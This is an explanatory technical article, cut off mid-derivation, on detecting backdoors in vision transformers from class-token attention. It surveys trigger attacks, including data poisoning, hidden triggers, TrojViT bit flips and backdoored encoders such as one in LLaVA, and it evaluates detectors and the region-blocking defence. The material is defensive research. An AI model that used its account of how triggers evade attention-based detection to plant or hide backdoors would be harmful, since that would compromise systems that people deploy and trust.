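# Detecting backdoors in vision transformers from the class token's attention to image patches

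## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a backdoor does to it

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network. The network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to detect triggers by reading the network's attention weights, which set how strongly each square feeds into the rest of the computation. The network already computes these weights for every image, so reading them takes little extra computation, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

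How well this can work depends on how the architecture moves information around, and on which part of the model the attacker changed.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer design. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map converts into a vector called the patch's token. The model then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the order of the tokens alone gives the later computation no information about where each patch was in the image.

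The model places one extra token, the class token (usually written CLS), in front of the patch tokens. It starts from the same learned vector for every image, so it initially holds no information about the picture. All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's current vector.

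After the last layer a classification head, typically a single linear layer in a fine-tuned model, converts the final state of the class token into one score per class. It ignores the 196 patch tokens. Whatever in the image affects the answer, a trigger included, must therefore have entered the class token through attention in some layer. This is the main reason to look there. (Some related architectures, such as the Swin transformer, have no class token, so methods that read its attention don't carry over to them directly.)

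### One row of the attention matrix

In the attention step each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention weights come from comparing queries with keys:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Row $i$ of $A$ holds token $i$'s attention weights over all the tokens, including itself, and these weights sum to one. The output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

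A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own learned maps, and each is an attention head. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197 entries, about 5.6 million weights. Most of them describe how patches read other patches. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, a detector that later sections take up at length, keep only the class token's row in each matrix. They drop the weight the class token gives itself and rescale the rest to sum to one:

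$$\tilde a^{(\ell,h)}_i = \frac{A^{(\ell,h)}_{0,i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{(\ell,h)}_{0,j}}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

The index 0 stands for the class token, $\ell$ for the layer and $h$ for the head. Each image therefore has one value per patch, head and layer, or 28,224 values in the Base model.

This example uses a toy image with four patches and $D_h = 64$, the Base model's value, so the formula divides every dot product by 8. The dot products in the first line are invented.

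| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key dot product | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Divided by 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 2.718 | 2.718 | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 |
| Attention weight | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.447 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Rescaled over patches | – | 0.197 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 |

In this head the class token draws a little over half of its patch information from patch 2. Suppose a trigger lands in patch 4 and raises that patch's dot product from 0 to 40. The exponential for patch 4 goes from 1 to about 148, and the rescaled row becomes 0.017, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.920. The patch that had the least weight now has 92% of it, although the other three scores haven't changed. In *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) named this effect attention hijacking. The softmax makes it easy to produce,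 because adding a fixed amount to one score multiplies that patch's weight relative to every other patch's. Adding the same amount to all the scores would leave the row unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

A common way to compress such a row into a single number is Shannon entropy:

$$\mathcal H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i \log \tilde a_i$$

With natural logarithms, the clean row has an entropy of 1.16 and the row with the trigger has an entropy of 0.36. For four patches, entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one patch, to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, when the weight is spread evenly. The maximum rises to $\log 196 \approx 5.28$ for 196 patches, but a model with 32-pixel patches has only 49 of them and a maximum of 3.89, so an entropy threshold set on one model means little on another. Entropy also ignores which patch gets the weight. If a head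 puts 92% of its weight on a patch showing a dog's face and spreads the rest in the same proportions as in the row with the trigger, the entropy is also 0.36.

### Where the attacker plants the backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the problem in *BadNets* for convolutional networks, the older kind of image classifier. A user pays someone else to train a model, or downloads one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A competent attacker makes sure that the backdoored model passes this check. In their road-sign experiment, a sticker on a stop sign made the network report a speed limit, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor because no test image carries the trigger. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker has put into the model, whereas an adversarial example is an input crafted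 to exploit weaknesses in a model nobody has tampered with.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker inserts a small share of images, each with the trigger added and its label changed to the target class, and the model learns the trigger as a strong feature of that class. A more careful attacker leaves the labels correct. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used 600 poisoned training images, about 0.05% of ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), with correct labels and no trigger visible to a human inspector.

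An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a released pretrained encoder. The encoder is everything below the classification head, and few users train their own. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that classifiers built for different tasks on one backdoored encoder all inherit the backdoor. Its experiments included the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. A backdoored encoder can also affect systems that don't classify images. One of the attacks Huang and colleagues use to test their detector compromises only the vision encoder of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images.

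Finally, the attacker can leave most or all of the encoder unchanged and alter the weights near the output. In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) changed 345 bits in the stored weights of a finished model, which then assigned 99.64% of ImageNet test images to the target class when the trigger was present. Zheng and colleagues choose the weights from both the last attention layer and the classification layer, whereas Huang and colleagues treat the attack as one on the classification head that doesn't modify the encoder.

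If a backdoor leaves the encoder unchanged, the model's attention weights on a triggered image are identical to those of a clean model on the same image. Any peak on the trigger then shows that the pattern is conspicuous to an ordinary encoder, not that the model has learned to link it to the target class. The same applies to the experiment by Subramanya and colleagues, who poisoned the training data but trained only the final linear layer on top of a frozen network. TrojViT remains a plausible target for attention-based detection mainly because its attackers optimised the trigger to draw attention. A head backdoor with a less conspicuous trigger might produce no attention peak at all.

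### Kinds of trigger

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main families of triggers. A patch trigger is a small, localised pattern such as a sticker or a coloured square. A blended trigger is a second image or texture laid faintly over the whole picture. A warped trigger bends the picture slightly without adding a foreign object. A frequency-based trigger changes the strength of certain spatial frequencies, which alters every pixel very slightly. Some attacks generate a different pattern for every image, and others use natural objects such as glasses.

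The number of patches a trigger touches is its most important property for class-token attention. A sticker can fit within one patch or a few, while blending, warping and frequency changes affect essentially all 196 patches, so no single patch has to stand out.

In an intermediate case, Zheng and colleagues split a trigger into pieces and placed each piece in a different patch. When tested on a vision transformer, the split trigger succeeded on 99.9% of images, while compact triggers at two different positions succeeded on 89.6% and 94.7%. They attribute the gap to the choice of patches, since some patches influence the output more than others. This is a problem for a defender who looks for a single area of high attention, because an attacker can make a trigger more effective by splitting it up.

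### What "detection" can mean

Papers on backdoors use the word detection for quite different jobs, and good results on one of them say little about the others.

Class-token attention most closely fits the task of detecting triggered images while a model is in use, when the defender must decide whether each incoming image carries a trigger. *TED++* (2025) compares this to a firewall for a deployed model. The defender has the triggered image, so any effect the trigger has on attention is present in the model's computation on that image.

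Locating the trigger means finding which part of the image it occupies, usually in order to cover it or paint over it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, do this without access to attention by reconstructing one region of the image at a time and checking whether the prediction changes. They caution that a changed prediction doesn't prove there is a trigger, because removing the main object also changes the prediction. A high attention weight is ambiguous in the same way, since it could fall on either the trigger or the main object. Locating a trigger is also harder than flagging its presence in one respect, because a detector may correctly classify a row of attention weights as abnormal without identifying the cause.

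Filtering out poisoned training images happens before or during training and requires the dataset. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer who gets a finished model from a third party generally doesn't have it. Attention may also be a poor guide to which training images are poisoned. Subramanya and colleagues' poisoned images contain no visible trigger, so a test can't find them by looking for attention on a trigger patch.

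All of these examine images, whereas Lyu and colleagues tried to determine whether a model is backdoored at all. They trained 600 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 600 on MNIST (handwritten digits), half of them with backdoors. They counted a head as hijacked if, on enough images, the token with the trigger received the largest weight in more than a set share of the matrix's rows. The class token's row is only one of these. On CIFAR-10, 99.33% of backdoored models and 17.67% of clean ones had at least one hijacked head. On MNIST, 96.33% of backdoored models had one, but so did 64.33% of clean ones.

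A defender inspecting a model has no triggered image to feed it, so Lyu and colleagues tried many random 3 by 3 pixel patterns. They kept those that pushed more than 80% of clean images of one class to the same wrong answer, and then looked for hijacked heads. This method reached an accuracy of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Hijacked heads are common in clean MNIST models, so the first step, which relies on predictions, must account for much of the accuracy there. The search also benefited from using patterns close in size to the attack's triggers, which measured 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels.

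### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. If $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ the target class,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_x\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{tgt}}\big]$$

Papers differ on which images to count. Popovic and colleagues include images that already belong to the target class, and note that others leave them out. The difference is small when the attack nearly always works, but matters more when it rarely does. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger scores 10% with those images included and 0% with them left out. Subramanya and colleagues count only images from one chosen source class.

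For detectors, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{triggered images flagged}}{\text{all triggered images}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{clean images flagged}}{\text{all clean images}}$$

The true positive rate is normally measured over all triggered images, including those on which the attack failed. If an attack succeeds only 60% of the time, a detector that responds to the trigger's control over the output might miss many of the other 40%. Those misses would lower its true positive rate even though they did no harm.

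Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when triggered images are rare, as they presumably are in practice. Suppose a detector catches every triggered image and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a test of 10,000 images with 500 triggered, it raises 500 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If only one image in 10,000 is triggered, it raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Huang and colleagues put triggers in 5% of their test images by default, the same proportion as in the first example.

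Both rates depend on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the triggered image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not measure whether a defender could have found a good threshold beforehand, without triggered images to tune it on.

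### The hypothesis

Subramanya and colleagues argued early on that if a model gives the target answer only when the trigger is present, the trigger dominates the decision, so a map of what the decision depends on should highlight it. They used gradient rollout, a map that combines attention weights with their effect on the predicted class's score. Huang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the class token's plain attention weights. The general hypothesis is that a trigger that controls the output should be visible in what the class token attends to.

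Some causal evidence supports it. When Lyu and colleagues disabled the hijacked heads in their backdoored vision transformers, the attack success rate fell by 55 percentage points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images fell by fewer than 5. But they removed everything those heads contributed, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the backdoor depends on those heads than that it depends on the attention weights in the class token's row.

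The hypothesis could fail because of how the architecture works. The class token receives each patch's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a patch with a modest weight and a large value vector can still strongly affect the result. Patch tokens also attend to one another, and after a few layers the token at one position may hold information from a trigger elsewhere. The class token could then pick up the trigger's influence while giving its largest weights to parts of the image without the trigger. A trigger that alters every patch may also shift all the class token's attention weights slightly without producing a peak.

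Inferring a trigger from an attention peak is even less reliable than the reverse, as the clean MNIST models with hijacked heads suggest. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, judge that two earlier defences based on unusual attention maps work well only against patch triggers. Huang and colleagues disagree about this limit. They say a faint trigger spread over the whole image still disturbs attention, but it narrows some heads' attention and widens others', so a detector has to compare the heads to find it.

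## Blocking the region the model attends to most

A defender doesn't have to know whether an image contains a trigger to disarm it. If the trigger controls the answer, it may be enough to find the region that influences the answer most, cover it, and classify the image again. Subramanya and colleagues tried this on vision transformers in 2022. In 2024, the same group (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues) published a longer account, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, at the computer-vision conference WACV. It compared more architectures and added triggers that cover the whole image.

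The idea came from work on convolutional networks. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the most influential region of an image, pastes it onto clean images, and treats the region as an attack if it changes many of their labels. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the region from every incoming image and paints in a plausible replacement before classifying again, which cut attack success rates from 100% to near 0%. Both find the region with Grad-CAM, a heatmap that combines a late convolutional layer's activations with the gradient of the predicted class's score. A vision transformer has no comparable layer, so Subramanya and colleagues needed a map built from attention.

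### From attention weights to a map of the image

The simplest such map is the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. But by that layer each patch token also contains information from other patches, so a large weight on a token doesn't mean that the patch at that position matters.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared the class token's attention to each input word with that word's effect on the model's prediction. They trained a six-layer language model with a class token to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They then blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

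Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix $W^{(\ell)}$. It mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the previous vector that each token keeps, and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \bar A^{(L)} \bar A^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar A^{(1)}$$

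Each entry of the product is a sum over all paths from one input token to one output token, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The class token's row of $R$, without its first entry, gives one value per patch.

A toy model with two patches and two layers shows how this can reverse a ranking. The attention weights are invented.

| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
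| Layer 1, class token's row | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, patch 1's row | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Layer 1, patch 2's row | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 2, class token's row | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rollout, class token's row | 0.450 | 0.245 | 0.305 |

In layer 2, the class token gives patch 1 four times as much weight as patch 2, but patch 1 took most of its attention input from patch 2 in layer 1. After the identity step, the class token's layer 2 weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for patch 1 and 0.1 for patch 2. Patch 2's weights in the layer 1 rows for those same three tokens are 0.05, 0.45 and 1. The total for patch 2 is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.305, which is higher than the total for patch 1.

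On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation with the blanking scores from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less on a pretrained sentiment classifier, where the last-layer correlation with another importance measure, input gradients, was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that a token's old vector and the attention output always count equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's output as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

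Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the model predicts. A photograph of a dog and a cat has one rollout map, and nothing in it separates the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "cat". *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, the documentation for the code that Subramanya and colleagues used, describes a class-specific variant called gradient rollout. It takes the score $y_c$ of a chosen class $c$, computes how that score would change with each attention weight, and multiplies the two:

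$$E^{(\ell)} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $H$ is the number of heads. The formula keeps an entry if, averaged over the heads, the attention there favours class $c$. With the usual settings, the code then sets the lowest 90% of entries in each layer to zero. It mixes in the identity matrix, rescales the rows and multiplies the layers together as before. For a 224 by 224 image, the class token's row becomes a 14 by 14 map.

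Some implementations don't follow this formula exactly. Orobix's *vit_explainability*, a library version of the method, stores the attention matrices during the forward pass, from the first layer to the last, and the gradients during the backward pass, from the last layer to the first. It then pairs the two lists without reversing either, so the first layer's attention is paired with the last layer's gradient. The code in *Suggestions of memory efficiency*, a PyTorch forum thread, does the same. If Subramanya and colleagues ran the code in this form, their maps don't match the formula. Their results would still validly measure how well those maps find triggers, but would be weaker evidence about why the maps find them.

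### The attack and the black square

For most of their localisation experiments, Subramanya and colleagues used the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, which produces the correctly labelled poisoned images described earlier. The attacker starts with a photograph $t$ from the target class and a photograph $\tilde s$ from some other class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. The attacker then searches for an image $z$ that solves

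$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t\rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $f$ gives the encoder's features and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel may move. To a person, $z$ looks like an ordinary target-class photograph, while its features resemble those of a triggered source image. The victim adds 600 such images to ImageNet and trains only the final linear layer, for 10 epochs. That layer learns to give features of this kind the target label, and real triggered images then fall into the same region.

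The trigger was a random pattern of 30 by 30 pixels. It covers 1.8% of a 224 by 224 image but overlaps four to nine of the image's 16-pixel patches, depending on its position. The group ran the attack on ten randomly chosen pairs of source and target classes, such as electric locomotive and tiger beetle. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each pair's attack success rate is measured on 50 images and the averages cover 500.

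The defence computes the gradient rollout map for whichever class the model predicts. It smooths the map by summing values within a window, so that it finds a small region with a high total rather than an isolated peak. It then covers that region with a black square, by default the same size as the trigger, runs the model again, and uses the second prediction as the final answer.

The defence treats every image alike and does not classify any as triggered or clean, so it has no true or false positive rate, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, covered in a later section, detect triggered images by testing how patch-level changes affect the label. Subramanya and colleagues say the second forward pass doubles the running time. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass, which methods based on raw attention avoid.

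### Results on a patch trigger

The figures below are for the hidden-trigger attack. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the black square and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The IoU values come from the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | IoU |
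|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.04% | 76.94% | 0.47 |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.72% | 74.20% | 0.66 |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.26% | 76.00% | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.59% | 58.95% | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.67% | 55.37% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.94% | 63.53% | 0.039 |

ViT-Base is the standard vision transformer. CaiT is a deeper variant that ends with attention layers for the class token. PatchConv is a convolutional network that uses an attention block to gather its final features. The last three are ordinary convolutional networks, for which the group used Grad-CAM.

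Blocking prevented nearly three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks on ViT-Base and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. On CaiT, it lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, and the model still assigned the attacker's label to almost a third of triggered images. The 2022 version of the work lists CaiT's accuracy before blocking as 85.3% and its attack success rate as 83.9%, but its figures after blocking are the same as those used here, so blocking may have lowered CaiT's accuracy by as much as 11 points.

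Blocking lowered the convolutional networks' clean accuracy by more than 10 points and gave them almost no protection. On ResNet50, the attack even became slightly more successful. For the pair mountain bike and iPod, blocking lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38% and raised the attack success rate from 42% to 62%. The black square was probably covering the bicycle and leaving the trigger in place, which may also explain the overall results.

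When the square does hit the trigger, the model often classifies the image correctly. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before blocking and 66.0% after, compared with 77.4% for the same class without a trigger. On CaiT, accuracy on triggered images rose from 5.8% to 56.8%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between pairs. On ViT-Base, attack success fell from 84% to 6% for electric locomotives, but only from 68% to 30% for mountain bikes.

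The defence works well on ViT-Base with an IoU of 0.47. For two squares of equal size, that corresponds to covering about 64% of the trigger, if the overlap is the same in every image. ResNet50's 0.039 corresponds to under 8%. ViT-Base's value may also understate how well the map finds triggers that work, because the average may include triggered images on which the attack failed. On those images, a map for the correct class should highlight the object. This would explain why IoU rises with the attack success rate among the three models with attention, from 0.27 at 38.4% to 0.66 at 81.6%. The same effect would lower ResNet50's value, but it can't explain the whole gap, because VGG16 had a higher attack success rate than PatchConv and a lower IoU.

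Subramanya and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, citing two more explanation methods that did not lower the attack success rate on ResNet18. But SentiNet and Februus had used Grad-CAM to locate triggers in convolutional networks, under attacks that change the network itself, often by training it on images with a visible trigger. The failure here may therefore depend on the combination of a convolutional network, a hidden trigger and a frozen encoder. The defence also works on PatchConv, which is mostly convolutional, so a final attention step may matter more than attention throughout the network.

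There is better evidence that attention makes these models easier to attack. Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention layers of a smaller transformer, ViT-Small, with layers that mix patches using the same learned weights for every image. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%. The group suggests that attention lets a few tokens dominate the features, and that fixed mixing weights make this harder. If so, the dominance that makes a patch trigger effective in a transformer also makes the trigger easier to find.

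### Block size and training with blocks

The black square in these experiments was the same size as the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. The group varied the square's side from 10 to 70 pixels on images with the same 30-pixel trigger. Attack success was lowest at 30 pixels and, in the 2024 account, stayed below the rate without the defense at every size tested. Accuracy on clean source images changed little. So a rough guess at the trigger's size seems to be enough, at least for a single compact trigger.

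It isn't clear why larger squares did worse, since a 70-pixel square centred on the trigger would cover all of it. The smoothing window may have grown with the square and selected a different region, or a large black area may itself disturb the prediction.

To recover the lost accuracy, the group also blocked the most influential 30 by 30 region of each image during training. This forces the model to use more of the image, and it learns to classify images that contain black squares. With the test-time defence applied, the change raised ViT-Base's accuracy on clean source images from 73.2% to 76.4% and lowered attack success from 16.4% to 12.6%. Another version dropped the tokens with the highest map values instead of blacking out part of the image, which is possible because transformers accept sequences of different lengths. That version reached 82.67% accuracy and 8.0% attack success after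 the defence.

The token-dropping figures may not be directly comparable with the others. With 50 images per pair, an average over ten pairs must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, and 82.67 is not. The figures are probably averages over a different set of pairs, so some of the improvement could come from easier classes. Even before the test-time defence, the token-dropping model's accuracy on clean source images was 88.33%, against 77.4% for the standard model, a surprisingly large gain from a change in training.

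### Triggers without a location

Blocking relies on the trigger being confined to one small region, but *WaNet* (2021) uses a warp that spans the whole image as its trigger. A 30-pixel square leaves about 98% of the warped image uncovered, so even a perfect attention map could not locate a square that contains the whole trigger.

Subramanya and colleagues tested the defence on ViT-Base with this attack. Blocking the peak of the map lowered attack success from 41.8% to 36.0%. Blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%, so only 3.6 points of the 5.8-point drop depend on the map. If these averages also rest on 500 images, those 3.6 points are 18 images, which is thin evidence that the map helps at all. The group thinks the map still finds the region that does most to push the image towards the target class. They may be right, but blocking that region would then only weaken the attack a little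 and leave the trigger in place.

Blocking reduced the attack success rate more when the trigger was blended into the image. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* tests an attack that lays a faint "Hello Kitty" pattern over the whole image. Blocking cut its success rate from 86.0% to 65.2% over five pairs, so most triggered images still got the target label. Some parts of a recognisable picture may matter more than others, even when the picture is faint. But there is no random-block comparison for this attack, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point drop came from using the attention map to choose the blocked region.

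A trigger split into several compact pieces, like TrojViT's, can also cause problems because one square can cover only the pieces that lie close together. Repeating the procedure might remove the remaining pieces one by one, but clean accuracy would fall further with each repetition.

### What the frozen encoder implies

In the main experiments the poisoned images changed only the final linear layer, so the attention weights match those of a clean model, as explained earlier. The formula for the linear layer shows where the two models' maps can still differ. Write $z(x)$ for the final state of the class token on image $x$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the linear layer's weights and bias for class $c$. Then

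$$y_c(x) = w_c \cdot z(x) + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}} = w_c \cdot \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}$$

The encoder alone determines $z(x)$ and its derivatives, so these are the same in both models, as are the attention entropies and plain rollout maps. The gradient rollout maps can differ only through $w_c$. They differ partly because the poisoned training changed each class's weights, and partly because the two models usually predict different classes on a triggered image, so the defence computes the map for a different $c$.

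Subramanya and colleagues report that none of the clean models assigned triggered images to the target class, while the poisoned ViT-Base assigned 61.4% of them to it. No statistic computed from raw attention alone could distinguish the poisoned ViT-Base from the clean one. The success of blocking is therefore evidence that the gradient of the predicted class helps to find a trigger, and this success doesn't carry over to detectors that use the class token's attention weights without that gradient.

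Attention still contributes to the map, because it multiplies the gradient. A patch with almost no attention weight in any layer can't appear on the map, however strongly the score depends on it. The trigger must therefore have received some attention even though nobody had tampered with the encoder. In another experiment, the group pasted patches onto a random half of ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on each model's features to recognise the altered images. The classifier was most accurate on ViT features, and ViT also had the highest attack success rate in that comparison. The trend wasn't consistent across architectures, and the group doesn't regard the experiment as conclusive. Still, the result is consistent with a simple explanation of the attack, in which the pretrained encoder already responds distinctively to a pasted square and the poisoned linear layer only has to map that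 response to a label.

A detector based on raw attention would respond to the same sticker in the same way on a clean model, and it might also flag a harmless sticker that looks similar. Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal either problem. That would require testing the detector on images with harmless stickers and comparing its results with those from a clean model on the same triggered images. Even without stickers, some background patches attract strong attention, as a later section describes.

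The argument applies only if the encoder stays fixed. An attacker who retrains the encoder can change the attention weights, and some attacks aim to do so. According to Huang and colleagues, BadViT optimises a patch trigger so that attention concentrates on it. An attention peak may then reflect both the attacker's changes to the model and how conspicuous the pattern already was. Comparing the attacked model with a clean one on the same images would separate the two effects.

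The hidden-trigger attack can't easily provide that comparison. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it is ineffective against networks trained from scratch. This makes sense because the attacker fits the poisoned images to the features of one particular encoder, and the fit can break down once training changes those features. Subramanya and colleagues trained a ViT-Small from scratch on poisoned images with visible triggers, and the attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images. They report no blocking results for that model, though it would have been the more informative test because the backdoor had a chance to alter attention during training. The hijacked heads that Lyu and colleagues found in fully trained CIFAR-10 models suggest that training on a trigger can change the attention weights.

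## Attention entropy, and why triggers spread over the whole image escape it

If training raises the scores of the patches that carry a trigger, the effect on the class token's attention depends on how many patches gain and by how much. The following calculation is an illustration with invented scores. Suppose $k$ of 196 patches gain a score advantage $d$ and the rest have equal scores. Together the $k$ patches get this share of the attention:

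$$s = \frac{k\,e^{d}}{k\,e^{d} + 196 - k}$$

Here $d$ is the advantage after dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$. In the Base model, $d = 5$ means the dot product is 40 higher, as in the earlier toy example.

| Patches with the trigger | Share, $d=3$ | Entropy, $d=3$ | Share, $d=5$ | Entropy, $d=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5.09 | 43% | 3.68 |
| 4 | 30% | 4.72 | 76% | 2.89 |
| 16 | 64% | 4.29 | 93% | 3.20 |
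| 49 | 87% | 4.42 | 98% | 4.01 |
| 196 | 100% | 5.28 | 100% | 5.28 |

In the toy image with four patches, this rise gave one patch 92% of the attention. Here it gives 43%, because 195 other patches also receive attention. With $d = 3$, a trigger in one patch barely lowers the entropy. Among the sizes in the table, entropy is lowest at four patches for $d = 5$ and at 16 for $d = 3$. It is higher for smaller triggers because they draw too little attention, and for larger ones because they spread the attention over more patches.

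When a trigger raises the attention scores of all 196 patches by the same amount, the increase cancels in the softmax and the distribution over patches doesn't change. This may partly explain why blocking the most influential region did so little against WaNet's warp.

A real whole-image trigger won't raise every patch's score by the same amount, but only the differences between scores affect attention. If half the patches gain 3 and the other half gain 2, the first half gets 73% of the attention, and the entropy falls only from 5.28 to 5.17.

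### Triggers that don't line up with the patches

A trigger's edges need not match the patch grid, because the attacker draws it in pixels. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, used square triggers with sides 1/16 of the image's shorter side. On a 224 by 224 image that is 14 pixels, slightly less than the width of a 16-pixel patch. At a random position, the square stays inside a single patch about 4% of the time, touches two patches 32% of the time, and touches four patches 64% of the time. At the exact centre of the image, it covers one corner of each of four patches, or 19% of each patch's area.

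A patch's token starts as a linear map of its pixels, so a trigger fragment in the corner of a patch will usually change the token less than a trigger that fills the patch. If a trigger straddled four patches and each fragment still gained the full advantage of 5, the trigger's share of attention would rise from 43% to 76%. If each fragment gained a quarter of that advantage, the share would fall to 7%. The same dilution affects a trigger much smaller than a patch, because its token also describes the ordinary pixels around it. An attacker who edits image files can try different positions and keep the one that works best, but an attacker who puts a sticker on an object has little control over where it falls on the patch grid.

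### Upper bounds on the entropy

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, derive upper bounds on the entropy for patch triggers and whole-image triggers. They work with multimodal models, which answer questions about images and whose attention covers text as well as image tokens. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention that goes to the image, $T$ the number of image tokens and $k$ the number that contain the trigger. For a fixed total, entropy is highest when every token has the same weight. If all the image's attention lands on the trigger, the ceiling is therefore the entropy with a weight of $\alpha/k$ on each of the $k$ tokens. A whole-image trigger occupies all $T$ tokens, so $k$ becomes $T$:

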